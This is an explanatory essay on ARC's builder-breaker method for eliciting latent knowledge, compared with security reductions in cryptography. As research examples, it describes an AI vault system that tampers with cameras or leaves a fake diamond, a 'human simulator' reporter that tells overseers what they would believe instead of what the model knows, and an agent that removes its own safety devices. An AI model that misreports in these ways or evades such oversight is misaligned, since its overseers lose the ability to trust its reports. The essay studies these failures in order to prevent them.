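# Builder–breaker counterexample games and their distance from security reductions in AI alignment

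## Hidden knowledge in AI models and what a security reduction proves

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the open problem of how to train an AI model to report what it knows, including facts its trainers cannot check. It is a problem in AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems act as people intend. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) described ELK in December 2021, along with a two-player game, played on paper, for working on it. A builder proposes a way to train the model, and a breaker then describes a situation in which that training would produce a dangerous or dishonest model. If the description holds up, the builder has to propose a different method.

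ARC is a nonprofit that develops methods for analysing neural networks from the inside. Its founder and executive director, Paul Christiano, led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on people's ratings of their output. The OpenAI Foundation has since appointed him to its board.

Christiano has compared the game to the early, informal stage of modern cryptography. Cryptographers now want an encryption scheme to have a reduction, which is a proof that anyone who could break the scheme could also solve some problem that looks very hard. It isn't enough that known attacks fail. The game does not produce a reduction by itself. How large the gap is, and whether anyone could close it, depends on the details of the game and the reduction, starting with the problem ARC applies the game to.

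### The SmartVault

In *Eliciting latent knowledge* (2021), Christiano, Cotra and Xu explain the problem with an imaginary security system called the SmartVault, a building that holds a diamond. Its many sensors and actuators can work together to stop even a sophisticated robbery. The owner can watch the room through a camera but does not know how to operate the actuators, so an AI system operates them.

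The

 system's central component is the predictor, a trained model. It takes the camera's footage so far and a candidate sequence of actions, and forecasts what the camera will show if the vault carries out those actions. People judge these forecasts, and another model learns to imitate their judgments. A search procedure (the planner) then goes through many candidate sequences and picks one whose forecast looks good. For simplicity, one can imagine it trying every possible sequence.

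Some of these plans are simple enough for a person to follow, but many are not. People can still judge the result of any plan by checking whether the diamond is on its pedestal at the end of the camera footage. The system could therefore use plans its owner can't follow to protect the diamond better than the owner could.

The planner selects only for good footage. One plan might stop the thief, another might let the thief escape and put a convincing fake on the pedestal, and a third might tamper with the camera so that it keeps showing the diamond after the theft. If all three forecasts look the same, human judgments cannot distinguish the plans. The search can find a plan that loses the diamond but produces good footage even if no part of the system is trying to deceive anyone.

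Christiano and colleagues think it sensible to install more sensors, perhaps with cameras that watch each other, but they don't want to rely on this. A sufficiently complex plan might defeat all the sensors at once, and an owner who keeps adding sensors to guard the diamond against the vault's own AI is in an unstable position. Sending a person in to look might not solve the problem either, since in the worst case the system incapacitates the visitor and writes the visitor's report. People could also refuse to build systems that choose plans humans can't follow, but if such systems turn out to be very effective, somebody will have a strong incentive to build one.

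ARC's preferred approach starts from the idea that the predictor already has the missing information, at least in a limited sense. If it forecasts a picture of an undisturbed diamond because the plan interferes with the camera, something in its internal calculation must represent that interference, or the forecast could be right only by luck. The interference is also an ordinary kind of fact, since people understand what it means for a camera to show something other than what is in the room.

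So the developers add a second output to the network, the reporter. It shares the part of the computation that infers what is happening, but it answers questions in plain language instead of producing footage as the predictor does. With an honest reporter, the owner could ask whether the diamond will still be on the pedestal after each plan, and discard the plan if the answer is no, without having to learn how the tampering worked.

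The developers cannot train the reporter directly on the hard cases, because nobody can supply the right answers there, but they can train it on easy ones. For example, they could have a weak AI operate the vault. Its attempts at tampering would be so clumsy that people could always see what happened, and the developers could train the reporter on people's answers about that footage. They hope that a reporter trained this way will also answer honestly about plans that people do not understand. In ARC's game, the builder proposes a training strategy, which is a complete plan of this sort that specifies the data, the objective, the architecture and the learning algorithm.

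This strategy can fail because two different reporters give the same answers to every easy question. The direct translator puts the predictor's knowledge into human terms, while the human simulator works out what a person watching the footage would believe. The training data therefore cannot favour the direct translator, which is the honest reporter. *ARC's first technical report*, the Alignment Research Center's announcement accompanying the paper, describes the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's.

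An appendix to the paper states the task more exactly. It begins with an "unaligned benchmark": some architecture, some loss function (the measure of error that training drives down), and some optimisation algorithm. A solution has to supply a modified architecture with the same inputs and outputs, which can also answer a question after it has produced everything else, along with a modified training procedure. The resulting model must then meet three conditions:

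- It runs in about the same time as the benchmark model.
- When nobody asks it anything, its loss is about as low as the benchmark's.
- When somebody does ask, it does not give an answer that it unambiguously "knows" is worse than some other answer.

The quotation marks around "knows" are ARC's own, and the paper offers no formal definition of the word.

A solution must also be competitive, which Christiano and colleagues define as needing only a small amount more computation than training the unaligned benchmark. Ideally, they would like the extra computation to grow more slowly than the benchmark's own. Without this requirement, a builder could answer many objections by using more resources, for instance in an enormous effort to teach people everything the predictor has learned. Such a solution might be correct but go unused, since a developer could skip it and get a comparable system with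 far fewer resources.

The diamond stands in for a more worrying case, in which AI systems build a complicated factory and no human can tell whether it makes drones designed to kill people. "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" seeks a training strategy that works in the worst case, however capable the model becomes and whatever form its internal reasoning takes, because methods that depend on human understanding are expected to stop working with little warning. Christiano put the chance that such a strategy exists at perhaps 50%.

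### Encryption with a short key

A worst-case demand like this is hard to meet by testing, a problem cryptographers have long faced. An encryption scheme has to withstand every attacker, including those who have not yet devised their attack. Boneh and Shoup warn in *A Graduate Course in Applied Cryptography* that no amount of unit testing (automatic checks on small pieces of a program) will uncover a vulnerability in a cryptosystem. A reduction covers all attackers at once. Introductory courses usually teach reductions using a scheme whose security proof fits on a page.

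The scheme uses XOR, an operation that compares two bits and gives 1 if they differ and 0 if they agree. Applying it position by position to the message 0110 and the key 1010 gives the ciphertext 1100, and applying the key again gives back the message. If the key is uniformly random, as long as the message and never reused, this is the one-time pad. Every ciphertext is then equally likely whatever the message was, so even an eavesdropper with unlimited computing power learns only the message's length from it. But to send a gigabyte in secret, two people must already share a gigabyte of secret random bits, which is why the textbook chapter *Pseudorandom Generators* describes the plain one-time pad as usually far too impractical to use.

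A pseudorandom generator offers a substitute that needs fewer random bits. It is a deterministic algorithm G that stretches a short random string, the seed, into a longer string that looks random. The output cannot actually be random, as the University of Ottawa's *Cryptography Lecture 3* (2026) shows with a toy generator that turns 3 bits into 4. Its 8 seeds produce at most 8 outputs, but there are 16 strings of 4 bits. Anyone can list the possible outputs and check whether a given string is on the list. The generator's output always is, while a random 4-bit string is on it at most half the time.

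A program that tries to tell the two cases apart is called a distinguisher. Its advantage is the probability that it outputs "pseudorandom" on the generator's strings minus the probability that it does so on random ones. The list-checker has an advantage of at least 1 − 1/2 = 1/2, but with a seed of 1,024 bits its list would have up to 2^1024 entries, too many for any computer to search. The definition of a pseudorandom generator therefore requires only that every *efficient* distinguisher have a negligible advantage, which is a weaker condition than true randomness. A distinguisher is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some polynomial in the seed length n. An advantage is negligible if, for every constant c, it eventually falls below 1/n^c as n grows, as 2^−n does.

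A source can pass all the tests someone happened to try and still fail another efficient test. The Ottawa notes include a source of 8-bit strings in which each bit is 0 or 1 equally often and every pair of bits takes each of its four values equally often. A statistician looking for biased bits or correlated pairs would find none. Yet the second, third and sixth bits always add up to an even number. A distinguisher that checks only this sum outputs "pseudorandom" every time on the source and half the time on random strings, so its advantage is 1/2.

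Given a generator, encryption is simple. The two parties share a short random key k, and the sender computes the ciphertext as the message XOR G(k). The receiver computes G(k) too and applies it again. Is this secure? It depends on what "secure" means, and cryptographers settle that with an experiment. The lecture slides *Pseudorandom generators & encryption* set it out as follows:

1. The experimenter picks a random key.
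2. The attacker names two messages of equal length, m0 and m1.
3. The experimenter flips a fair coin, encrypts m0 or m1 accordingly, and hands over the ciphertext.
4. The attacker guesses which message it was, and wins if the guess is right.

Blind guessing wins half the time, so the scheme is secure if no efficient attacker wins with probability more than negligibly above 1/2. Letting the attacker choose the messages covers the realistic case in which an eavesdropper already knows that the message is one of two orders and only needs to learn which.

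The definition also implies guarantees it does not state. For example, the slides prove that under this definition no efficient program can guess even a single bit of a random message from its ciphertext noticeably better than a coin flip. If some program could guess the fifth bit, an attacker could choose one random message whose fifth bit is 0 and another whose fifth bit is 1, run the program on the ciphertext, and use its answer to win the experiment. This argument is a reduction, and the proof for the whole scheme has the same structure.

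### Turning an attacker into a distinguisher

Suppose somebody has an efficient attacker A that wins the guessing experiment with probability 1/2 + e. Nobody needs to know how A works. From it one can build a distinguisher D, which receives a string w and has to decide whether w came from the generator or is random:

1. D runs A until A names its two messages, m0 and m1.
2. D flips a fair coin to choose one of them, computes that message XOR w, and gives A the result as if it were an ordinary ciphertext.
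3. A makes its guess. If the guess is right, D outputs "pseudorandom". If it is wrong, D outputs "random".

In the first case, the string w came from the generator, so A has received a ciphertext made exactly as in the experiment and guesses correctly with probability 1/2 + e. D outputs "pseudorandom" with the same probability.

If w is random, A has received a one-time-pad ciphertext. The ciphertext has the same distribution whichever message D chose, so it carries no information about the coin flip. A was not designed for such inputs and may behave strangely on them, but its guess is still right with probability exactly 1/2, so D outputs "pseudorandom" half the time.

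The advantage of D is the difference, (1/2 + e) − 1/2 = e. With e = 0.1, D outputs "pseudorandom" on 60% of the generator's strings and on 50% of random ones. Even this small advantage is enough to tell the two sources apart reliably, because D can repeat the test. Given 1,000 strings, D would output "pseudorandom" about 500 times if all were random and about 600 times if the generator made them all from fresh seeds. A cutoff at 550 would give the wrong answer less than once in a thousand such trials.

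D is efficient if A is, because it adds only a coin flip and an XOR. So an efficient attacker with a non-negligible e would yield an efficient distinguisher with the same advantage. If G is a pseudorandom generator, no such distinguisher exists, so no such attacker exists either.

### The five components

The proof is short, but it needs five separate things, any of which can be missing from an argument that a system is safe.

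| Component | What it supplies | In the encryption example |
|---|---|---|
| Security definition | A precise statement of what an attacker must achieve to count as having broken the system | Winning the guessing experiment with probability non-negligibly above 1/2 |
| Adversary class | The set of attackers against which the guarantee holds | Every efficient algorithm that sees one ciphertext |
| Hardness assumption | An unproved but precise claim that some computational problem has no efficient solution | No efficient distinguisher separates G's output from random bits |
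| Transformation | A procedure that turns any successful attack into a solution of the hard problem | The construction of D from A |
| Quantitative bound | How much of the attacker's success survives the transformation | Advantage e against the scheme becomes advantage e against the generator |

The transformation lets the proof cover attackers that nobody has imagined. D uses A only by feeding it inputs and reading its outputs, so it would work equally well with an attack based on undiscovered mathematics, as long as the attack ran efficiently. The proof doesn't require anyone to list the possible attacks or judge which are plausible.

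However, the proof shows only that the scheme is secure if the generator is. Most computer scientists believe that pseudorandom generators exist, but nobody has proved it. A proof would also settle the P versus NP question, which asks whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. According to the Ottawa lecture, if the answer were yes, there would be no pseudorandom generators and this kind of encryption would fail. I think most of the reduction's value is that it moves the problem from encryption to generators, though one could fairly object that this is all it does.

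People can test a generator against a definite criterion by looking for biased bits, correlations and hidden sums like the one above. Every scheme that relies on the generator benefits from that testing.

The bound matters because many reductions lose some of the attacker's advantage, while this one loses none. Suppose a transformation turned an attacker with advantage e into a distinguisher with advantage only e/1,000. Even if no distinguisher had an advantage above 0.0001, e could then be as high as 0.1, and an attacker could still win the guessing experiment 60% of the time.

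A reduction also proves nothing about attacks that its security definition leaves out. In the guessing experiment, the attacker sees a single ciphertext. Suppose instead that the two parties encrypt two messages with the same key. The attacker names two pairs of messages, one with the same message twice and the other with two different messages, and must guess which pair was encrypted. The scheme is deterministic, so encrypting the same message twice gives the same ciphertext twice, and the attacker wins every time by checking whether the two ciphertexts match. This attack doesn't contradict the theorem, and it works even if the generator has no flaw. *Pseudorandom generators & encryption* therefore defines security for multiple messages separately, with an experiment in which the attacker submits two lists of messages and receives the encryption of one whole list under a single key.

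## How one round of the game is played

A round of ARC's game has five moves. The builder and the breaker can be two people, or one person playing both roles in turn. In *My research methodology*, a blog post that predates the 2021 paper, Christiano describes his work as alternating between thinking of a plausible algorithm and thinking of a plausible story about how it fails.

Christiano and colleagues give the moves in this order:

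1. The builder proposes a training strategy.
2. The breaker proposes a test case, an imagined world in which the strategy might fail. It needs only the details that bear on whether the strategy works.
3. The builder describes the reporter they hope the strategy will produce in that world.
4. The breaker describes a bad reporter that the strategy could produce instead. The test case and the bad reporter together make up a counterexample.
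5. The builder can argue that the breaker's scenario is implausible. They may ask for more details and look for an inconsistency, or try to show that training would lead to the desired reporter after all.

If the builder wins this argument, the breaker has to find another test case, and if the breaker wins, the builder has to find another strategy. Before requiring a new strategy, ARC often lets the builder revise the desired reporter, perhaps using an idea from the bad one.

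### The first round

The builder first proposes the strategy from the SmartVault example, which is to train the reporter only on questions that people can answer confidently. This might work because the most natural way for the reporter to answer may be to put the predictor's understanding into words.

The breaker now needs a test case. It has to specify how the predictor works internally and how the people who label the training data arrive at their answers, but not irrelevant details such as who is president. The breaker supposes that the predictor and the labelers both reason with Bayes nets, but different ones.

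A Bayes net is a diagram of variables, called nodes, with arrows showing which variables depend directly on which others. Each node comes with the probabilities of its values, given the values of the nodes that point to it. Once someone observes the values of some nodes, the net determines the probabilities of the rest.

*How to do theoretical research, a personal perspective*, an essay based mostly on conversations with Christiano, contains a toy model. A camera shows a diamond if the diamond is there or if somebody has hacked the camera. Suppose a person thinks there is a 1 in 100 chance that the diamond is gone and, independently, a 1 in 1,000 chance that the camera is hacked (invented numbers). The person then sees a diamond on the screen. Either the diamond is there, which had probability 0.99, or it is gone and the camera is hacked, which had probability 0.01 × 0.001 = 0.00001. The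 person should conclude that the chance the diamond is gone is only about 1 in 99,000.

The predictor's net may be much larger, with nodes for things as small as the voltage on a wire. The predictor fixes the nodes for the footage so far and for the planned actions, works out the probabilities of the others, and forecasts the rest of the footage. If it forecasts footage of a diamond because of a hack, the hack shows up in the probabilities of some nodes. The person sees the same list of actions but can't follow it, so their estimate stays at 1 in 99,000.

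The builder can't dismiss the test case as unrealistic, even though Christiano and colleagues admit that no real neural network would be this tidy. The case is neither contradictory nor physically impossible, and the strategy is supposed to work however the predictor thinks. It also easily meets the other conditions for a valid counterexample. ARC's researchers find it hard to see why a strategy that works on messy predictors would fail on a tidy one, and they ran into similar counterexamples when they tried other simple test cases. Christiano writes in his blog post that he had not seen any alignment scheme that works *because* a model is complicated. This intuition could be wrong, but it puts the burden of proof on anyone who thinks messiness will help.

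The builder names the direct translator as the desired reporter. Suppose the person's net has a node for where the diamond is, with values such as "inside the SmartVault", "inside a robber's pack" and "out of the country". The predictor instead has a node for every point in space, recording what is at that point. The direct translator goes through the points until it finds the diamond, checks which of the person's categories that point falls into, and sets the person's node accordingly. It then answers questions from the person's nodes, just as the person would. ARC has no general recipe for these translations and no proof that one always exists, but the right translation is clear in a case this simple.

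The breaker answers with the human simulator, which runs the person's own inference on the early footage, the actions and the forecast footage, and ignores everything else the predictor has worked out. In the toy example, it would arrive at 1 in 99,000 and report that the diamond is safe, even though the predictor's nodes represent the theft.

The table compares the two reporters using made-up numbers. The developers train on 1,000 easy cases and later ask about 10 hard ones, in which the tampering would fool a person. The predictor's internal state contains the truth in every case.

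| Reporter | Training errors if every label is right | Training errors if people mislabel 5 easy cases | Wrong answers on the 10 hard cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct translator | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Human simulator | 0 | 0 | 10 |

Training uses only the easy cases, so with perfect labels the two reporters tie. If the labels contain mistakes, the human simulator scores better, because it reproduces the mistakes while the direct translator's correct answers are counted as errors. Christiano and colleagues mostly set label mistakes aside. They think there are several ways to get the error rate very low, and that breaking the tie is hard enough even with perfect labels.

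The hard cases would also not be rare, because with a human simulator answering the questions, the planner's search would again favour plans that hide a theft well enough, leaving the developers with the problem they started with.

The builder can still argue that the scenario is implausible, perhaps because translation is the more natural solution and training would settle on the direct translator anyway. But gradient descent, the training algorithm, adjusts the network's parameters in small steps to reduce its error, and it has no obvious tendency to favour one of two reporters with equal error. Christiano and colleagues don't claim to know which it would find. They count this uncertainty as a loss for the builder, who must now look for data on which the two reporters answer differently or for a way to penalise the human simulator.

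The breaker's argument shows only that nothing in the strategy rules out the human simulator, not that training will produce it. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026), a paper on training language models under varying degrees of oversight, uses the same two reporters outside the game to describe the gap between what a model internally represents and what an evaluator would conclude from limited evidence.

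Sometimes the builder does find an inconsistency. While working on a later strategy, Christiano imagined an AI that predicts everything, including people and computers, by simulating atoms. This was impossible, because the simulation would have to include, in full detail, the computer running it. But the breaker could repair the story by supposing that the AI reasons about some things more roughly, while still using concepts that are alien or lower-level than human ones. This repair brought back the original difficulty, and this time Christiano could not find a contradiction.

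### Why the players leave things vague

Nobody in the first round specified how large the network was or how many questions the developers asked. The breaker didn't need to know, since the human simulator defeats the strategy regardless. ARC usually begins with a loose idea that could lead to many training strategies, and the breaker tries to defeat all of them with one counterexample. The builder fills in more details only if this fails, which makes the breaker's job easier because a concrete plan gives the breaker more to attack.

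In *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion*, alignment researcher Abram Demski recommends the same order of work, with an informal early game and a formal late game. He thinks a good counterexample should rule out as many similar proposals as possible. If the breaker can find only a fiddly technical objection, that suggests the plan makes sense on its own terms and is ready for a more formal treatment. He prefers to think of the two players as cooperating to map out which plans could work, with each responsible for avoiding a different kind of mistake.

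Christiano and colleagues compare the vagueness of their strategies and counterexamples to that of informal proofs. Mathematicians often leave a proof informal because they expect they could formalise it if asked. Similarly, players in ARC's game should always be able to make a strategy or counterexample more precise. If they try and can't, they take it as a sign that they have trusted their intuitions too far.

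More precision can change what a test case seems to show. The toy model in *How to do theoretical research, a personal perspective* has two cameras. Write d for "the diamond is there", and h1 and h2 for "someone has hacked camera 1" and "someone has hacked camera 2". The first camera shows a diamond when d OR h1 is true, and the second when d OR h2 is true. An honest reporter should answer based on d. Answering based on "both cameras show a diamond" would be wrong, since someone may have hacked both. Now suppose that a single hack, h, controls both cameras. Both formulas become d OR h, and swapping d with h changes nothing. No rule that looks only at these formulas could tell the diamond from the hack, a difficulty that a story about thieves and cameras could easily hide. Either the problem is impossible in this case or the model leaves out something that distinguishes diamonds from hacks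 in reality, and the theorist has to go back to the real case to find out which.

Christiano points out a limit to the comparison with informal proof. Theorists who design graph algorithms also begin with vague hard cases, such as a graph made of two dense clusters with only two edges between them. But they can always write out every vertex and edge if they have to, whereas a story about the world can never be complete. He thinks this is usually a difference of degree in practice, because theorists rarely need to write out the whole graph. He seems right about the first round, where two short descriptions of Bayes nets were enough. It is less clear that he is right about a test case that depends on what a very capable network would learn from real data.

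This informality makes the game fast to play. ARC's researchers say they can try many strategies on paper in the time it would take to implement and test one. The essay on theoretical research describes spending a day or two at a time on one part of the cycle, and its author would start to worry after about three days without moving on to another. The same author calls most of the proposals in ARC's 2021 paper "potshots", quick attempts that each had some chance of working, though none did.

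One reader of Demski's essay worried that the players could move quickly in the wrong direction. Each time they accept a counterexample, they abandon a set of possible strategies, and after enough speculative dangers they may be considering only a few contorted ones. For example, if an AI is rewarded for approaching diamonds, a breaker would say that it might come to care about the reward process instead of diamonds. The players would then give up on ordinary reinforcement learning (training by reward) and look for something more elaborate. The reader would rather run experiments to find out which training conditions cause that failure.

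Demski replied that the builder is free to make this kind of argument, and that players who treat every counterexample as decisive are playing badly. His reply works well for a version of the game he also describes, in which the builder argues only that a plan will probably succeed. I find it less convincing for ARC's version. If the strategy has to work in every plausible world, an experiment in which the AI learned to care about diamonds would not be enough to defend it unless the builder could also explain why the AI had to learn this.

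### How the game ends

ARC hopes to reach one of two end states. In the better one, the builder has a strategy that nobody can break and that is ready for testing in practice. Christiano doesn't expect this to come with a literal proof of safety, and he thinks the remaining practical work would be far larger than the theoretical work. In the other end state, the breaker has a test case that defeats every strategy anyone can think of and makes the researchers doubt whether ELK is possible at all.

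Christiano also counts the second outcome as a kind of victory. If he had many stories about how particular algorithms fail and no new algorithms, he would try to combine the stories into a general account of why alignment might be impossible. Such an account could show which extra assumptions about the world any working method would need. A test case that defeats every known strategy does not prove impossibility, since someone may still think of a new one. A proof needs a formal statement of the problem, which *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) later supplied along with impossibility results.

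In a footnote, Christiano and colleagues say that their method plays a role similar to proof in theoretical fields or experiment in empirical ones. They share the common worry that theoretical work on alignment lacks good feedback, and they doubt that anyone can make robust progress without something like proof or experiment to check ideas against. The game does provide such a check. The human simulator exposed a specific flaw in a strategy that had seemed reasonable, which gave them a problem the next strategy had to overcome. But unlike a proof, the game cannot establish that a strategy works, because a surviving strategy has been tested only against the cases people thought of.

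### The order of moves in cryptography

The guessing experiment for encryption has a similar order of play. Cryptographers fix the encryption scheme first, and the attacker may then be designed specifically for it. Oded Goldreich argues in *Foundations of Cryptography* (2001) that the only justified assumptions about the adversary concern its computing power, not its strategy. Similarly, ARC's builder commits to a training strategy, and the breaker then picks the world where that strategy does worst.

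The builder has two options that a cryptographer lacks. The builder can define success after seeing the test case, because the desired reporter comes third in the order of moves. In the guessing experiment, a break is defined before anyone attacks. The builder can also argue that the breaker's scenario is implausible, whereas a cryptographer can't save a scheme from an efficient attack by arguing that nobody would think of the attack.

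The larger difference is that one could actually run a cryptographic experiment. In Shoup's *Sequences of Games* (2004), the attacker plays against a "challenger", and both are random processes that exchange messages according to fixed rules. The game therefore has a definite probability distribution, so the attacker has a definite probability of guessing right.

In ARC's game, people decide who has won by discussion, not by running a procedure. The test case is a description of a world, and the bad reporter is a description of a network that nobody has trained. The game also has no probability of winning to measure. In the first round, nobody estimated how often training would produce the human simulator. Under the worst-case rule, the breaker would have won whether that happened in one training run out of a hundred or in nearly all of them.

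## What counts as a win for the breaker

People decide each round by discussion, so the outcome depends on what they think the breaker has to show. Cryptographers settle this in advance with a security definition and an adversary class. ARC's game has a looser substitute for each: three conditions that a bad answer must meet, and a rule about which imagined worlds the breaker may use.

### Three conditions for a bad answer

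The breaker has to argue that the model gave a bad answer even though it knew better. Christiano and colleagues break this down into three claims:

- The model understands the question. It is enough if the model can predict how people would answer almost any hypothetical question about what the words mean.
- The answer is unambiguously wrong. Usually the question is about something concrete that people easily understand, and the situation is a central example of it, not a borderline one.
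- The model knows that the answer is wrong. This is most likely when the model correctly predicts the visible consequences of an event while reporting that the event did not happen.

Suppose the SmartVault's predictor forecasts that the camera will show a diamond because it predicts that a thief will leave a convincing fake. It can also predict how people use phrases like "still in the room". If the reporter answers that the diamond is still in the room, all three claims hold. People may not be able to follow how the thief got in, but they understand what it means for the diamond to be gone.

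A wrong or doubtful answer counts as a break only if it meets all the conditions. In each case below, the reporter answers that the original diamond is still in the vault.

| What happened | Is this a break? |
|---|---|
| A thief quickly swapped the diamond for a fake, and the predictor represents the swap | Yes |
| Over many years, somebody replaced the diamond's atoms one by one with new carbon atoms | No, because people could disagree about whether this is robbery |
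| Somebody used a trick that fooled the predictor as well | No, because the model does not know better |
| A thief took the diamond, but the predictor never learned what people mean by "diamond" | No, because the model does not understand the question |

The knowledge condition is the hardest to establish. A correct forecast is evidence that the model knows about the theft, but not proof. The model might have learned only that footage of this vault nearly always ends with a diamond on the pedestal. It would then forecast the right picture without representing the theft.

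This problem doesn't come up in the Bayes net test case, because the breaker decides what the predictor's nodes contain and can put the theft there. Nobody can do that with a real trained network. The conditions are therefore good enough for arguing about imagined networks, but unlike the guessing experiment for encryption, they don't describe an experiment that someone could run on a real one. Theorists proposed a formal definition of honesty only later, using causal diagrams.

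For now, ARC relies on human judgment. Christiano and colleagues say that the breaker must show that the model hid something that matters, and that they can decide informally, case by case, what matters. They think this is enough at least until someone finds a strategy with no unambiguous failures.

### Keeping to clear-cut questions

ARC calls this restricted problem narrow elicitation. It covers straightforward questions about the world and leaves out borderline cases and deeply confusing situations. The restriction keeps disputes rare because the players can drop any example they would have to argue about and look for a clearer one. The human simulator provides plenty of clear examples, since it gets even the simplest question wrong whenever a person watching the footage would, however well the predictor understands the world.

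Even a question that sounds simple, such as whether an object is a strawberry, can be hard to answer. An AI asked to make a strawberry from scratch might produce something that nobody could classify with certainty. Christiano and colleagues suggest asking instead why the object looks the way it does. People understand how a strawberry picked from a plant came to look that way, but not one that a machine assembled from atoms.

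The same approach works for footage of people. When people look healthy on camera, the ordinary explanation is that they are safe, they went on with their lives, and a working camera recorded them. But the camera might be pointed at a moving picture, the people might be actors or automata, or tiny computers might control some of their neurons. In these cases the scene looks normal only because somebody deliberately made it look that way. A reporter solves the narrow problem if it can distinguish the ordinary explanation from all the others. It doesn't have to describe what really happened, and ARC would accept "it just happened by chance" as an answer.

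ARC tests this idea on a chair. Suppose somebody secretly swaps the chair for an identical one at 7:05. The explanation that the chair looks the same because nothing has happened to it is then plainly false. If the person instead replaces the chair one tiny piece at a time over the next minute, people can argue about whether it is still the same chair, but that explanation is just as false. A breaker could presumably rescue the case of the diamond's atoms in the same way, by asking why the diamond looks unchanged.

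How much the reporter has to reveal depends on how much people could have understood. In another of ARC's examples, Alice asks Bob for a random number and he says 7 because tiny machines in his brain nudged a neuron. "Randomness" is an acceptable explanation, since people had no better one. But if Alice asks for the capital of France and a machine in Bob's brain produces the word "Paris", reporting that he answered because he learned it in school would be wrong. People have a model of how somebody recalls a fact, and that model is false in this case.

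Christiano and colleagues think narrow answers may be enough for safety. If it has become unclear whether the people in a predicted future are alive and healthy, something has already gone wrong, so the AI does not need to answer correctly in such cases. Harder questions about the long run could wait. A person could use narrow answers to choose which possible version of themselves a day from now they would most trust to make decisions. That version could choose the next, and so on, until one of them understood enough to judge the distant future.

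The definition excludes some attacks. ARC imagines a brilliant marketer who picks a ten-second advertisement to get the world to make more paperclips. Five years after seeing it, the viewer decides to devote their life to paperclips. Nothing in the footage is fake, and the viewer can look back over the five years without noticing anything wrong. ARC's best guess at a remedy is to compare the viewer with all the versions of the same person who might have seen a different advertisement, almost none of whom care about paperclips. ARC admits that making this comparison precise raises many complications. Until someone does so, a strategy could pass every narrow test and still permit this kind of manipulation, much as the encryption scheme that is secure for one message fails when the parties use the same key for two.

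### Which worlds the breaker may use

A cryptographic proof usually covers every attacker with limited computing power, whereas ARC's game covers possible worlds. Christiano and colleagues reject a strategy if it fails in any test case that is logically consistent and physically possible, however unlikely.

In practice, ARC doesn't use some kinds of counterexample, such as a reporter that answers every question correctly until 2022 and says "banana" from then on. This reporter does exactly as well as the direct translator on training data from before 2022, but ARC expects realistic regularisation (methods that discourage a network from learning needlessly odd behaviour) to deal with it.

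In *My research methodology*, Christiano also dismisses stories that require the model to be too weak, for instance unable to understand language. He is willing to add assumptions about the world if a failure story shows that alignment might need them. One example is his strategy-stealing assumption, which holds roughly that an AI working for people can gather influence as effectively as a hostile one while keeping those people safe.

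A rule that ignores likelihood would be too strict for cryptography, because an attacker can always try to guess the key. A guess at a 128-bit key is right about once in 3 × 10^38 attempts. A correct guess is still neither inconsistent nor physically impossible, so every scheme with a short key would count as broken under such a rule. Cryptographers avoid this by ignoring negligible probabilities.

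A formal version of ARC's game would need a similar allowance for a tiny rate of failure from bad luck in training, such as in the random numbers with which a network starts. Without it, perhaps no strategy could win. But it makes sense to demand that a strategy work however the predictor reasons, since that is a fact about the world and not a matter of luck.

One commenter on Christiano's post wanted to go further and allow assumptions that particular failures are unlikely. The commenter was designing an AI agent with built-in safety devices. In principle, the agent could wrongly predict that removing the devices would leave its hardware untouched and produce the most paperclips. The commenter proposed assuming that this mistake is very unlikely, supporting the assumption with simulations and experiments, and rejecting failure stories that depend on the mistake. This is a normal way to argue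 in engineering, but under ARC's rule, a predictor that could make such a mistake is a legitimate test case even if experiments never find one.

### A failure story that contradicted itself

Christiano's story about an AI that simulates atoms shows how players check whether a world is allowed. The story targets imitative generalization, a strategy in which developers search for a description of the world that people can understand, instead of letting gradient descent pick a model that nobody can understand. The description should look plausible to people and let them predict the training data, such as the next pixel of a video. The developers hope that people who can predict the footage this way can also work out whether someone has hacked the camera.

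The failure story in *My research methodology* goes as follows:

1. The AI learns to model the world as atoms. It predicts everything else, including what people do, by simulating the atoms involved.
2. The computer that stores the training data is made of atoms too. The AI finds an easy way to read the data off the simulated computer, and learns nothing else about how atoms relate to larger things.
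3. Any description that lets people predict the footage must include all these low-level facts. Further facts, about which atoms make up a diamond or a thief, don't improve the predictions. They only make the description as a whole less likely to be true.

The last step is a problem because the search can discard a statement people need. Suppose the search scores each description by multiplying how probable people find it by how probable it makes the data. One candidate contains only the low-level facts. Another adds a statement linking atoms to diamonds, which people think has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being right (an invented number). Both predict the footage equally well, so the longer description scores 1,000 times lower and the search discards it. People can then predict every pixel without knowing whether the diamond is in the vault.

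The contradiction was that no computer can simulate every atom of itself. Christiano repaired the story by letting the AI model some things more roughly, in concepts still alien to people. The repair doesn't change the calculation. As long as the AI can predict the footage without any statement in human terms, adding one lowers the probability with no benefit. Christiano thinks the repaired story could probably happen, but he allows that more detail might reveal another contradiction.

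Another commenter couldn't see why this would be dangerous, since people would notice that they could no longer answer basic questions about the world and would send the AI back to search for a better description. Christiano's account of an earlier strategy suggests a reply, which is that developers who refuse to use a model they don't trust may lose out economically to those who use it anyway. He rejects a strategy if it is either dangerous or uncompetitive, so the breaker wins whether developers use the model or refuse to.

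### How plausible is plausible enough?

Rohin Shah, a research scientist on DeepMind's AI safety team, liked the general approach but asked Christiano in the comments how one can tell that a failure story is compelling enough to justify abandoning an algorithm.

His example was iterated amplification, a strategy in which AI assistants help people evaluate what another AI does. Around 2016, critics had pointed out that it might struggle with translation if the people knew only one of the two languages. Years later, Christiano wrote up a more general objection, that an AI can learn things from a mass of data that neither the people nor their assistants can access. The two arguments looked fundamentally the same to Shah, which left the question of what had changed to make Christiano start on a different algorithm.

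In his reply under *My research methodology*, Christiano said he treats a story as plausible until someone shows it is implausible, which is a "pretty low bar". He doubted there was ever a time when he could not tell a story about how iterated amplification might fail, but until mid-2017 he thought something like it could work without too many big changes. He gave several reasons for the delay, including a move into applied work. He also said he was less clear in those years about what an algorithm had to achieve to be safe in the worst case, and had to work through many examples before he felt confident about it.

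This last reason suggests that lacking a definition causes practical problems. The translation objection was available in 2016, but without a clear idea of what would count as a failure, it was hard to tell whether the objection was fatal or just one more problem to fix. Christiano mentions that early cryptographers had similar trouble and, before they arrived at definitions such as semantic security, told informal stories about how someone might learn a secret.

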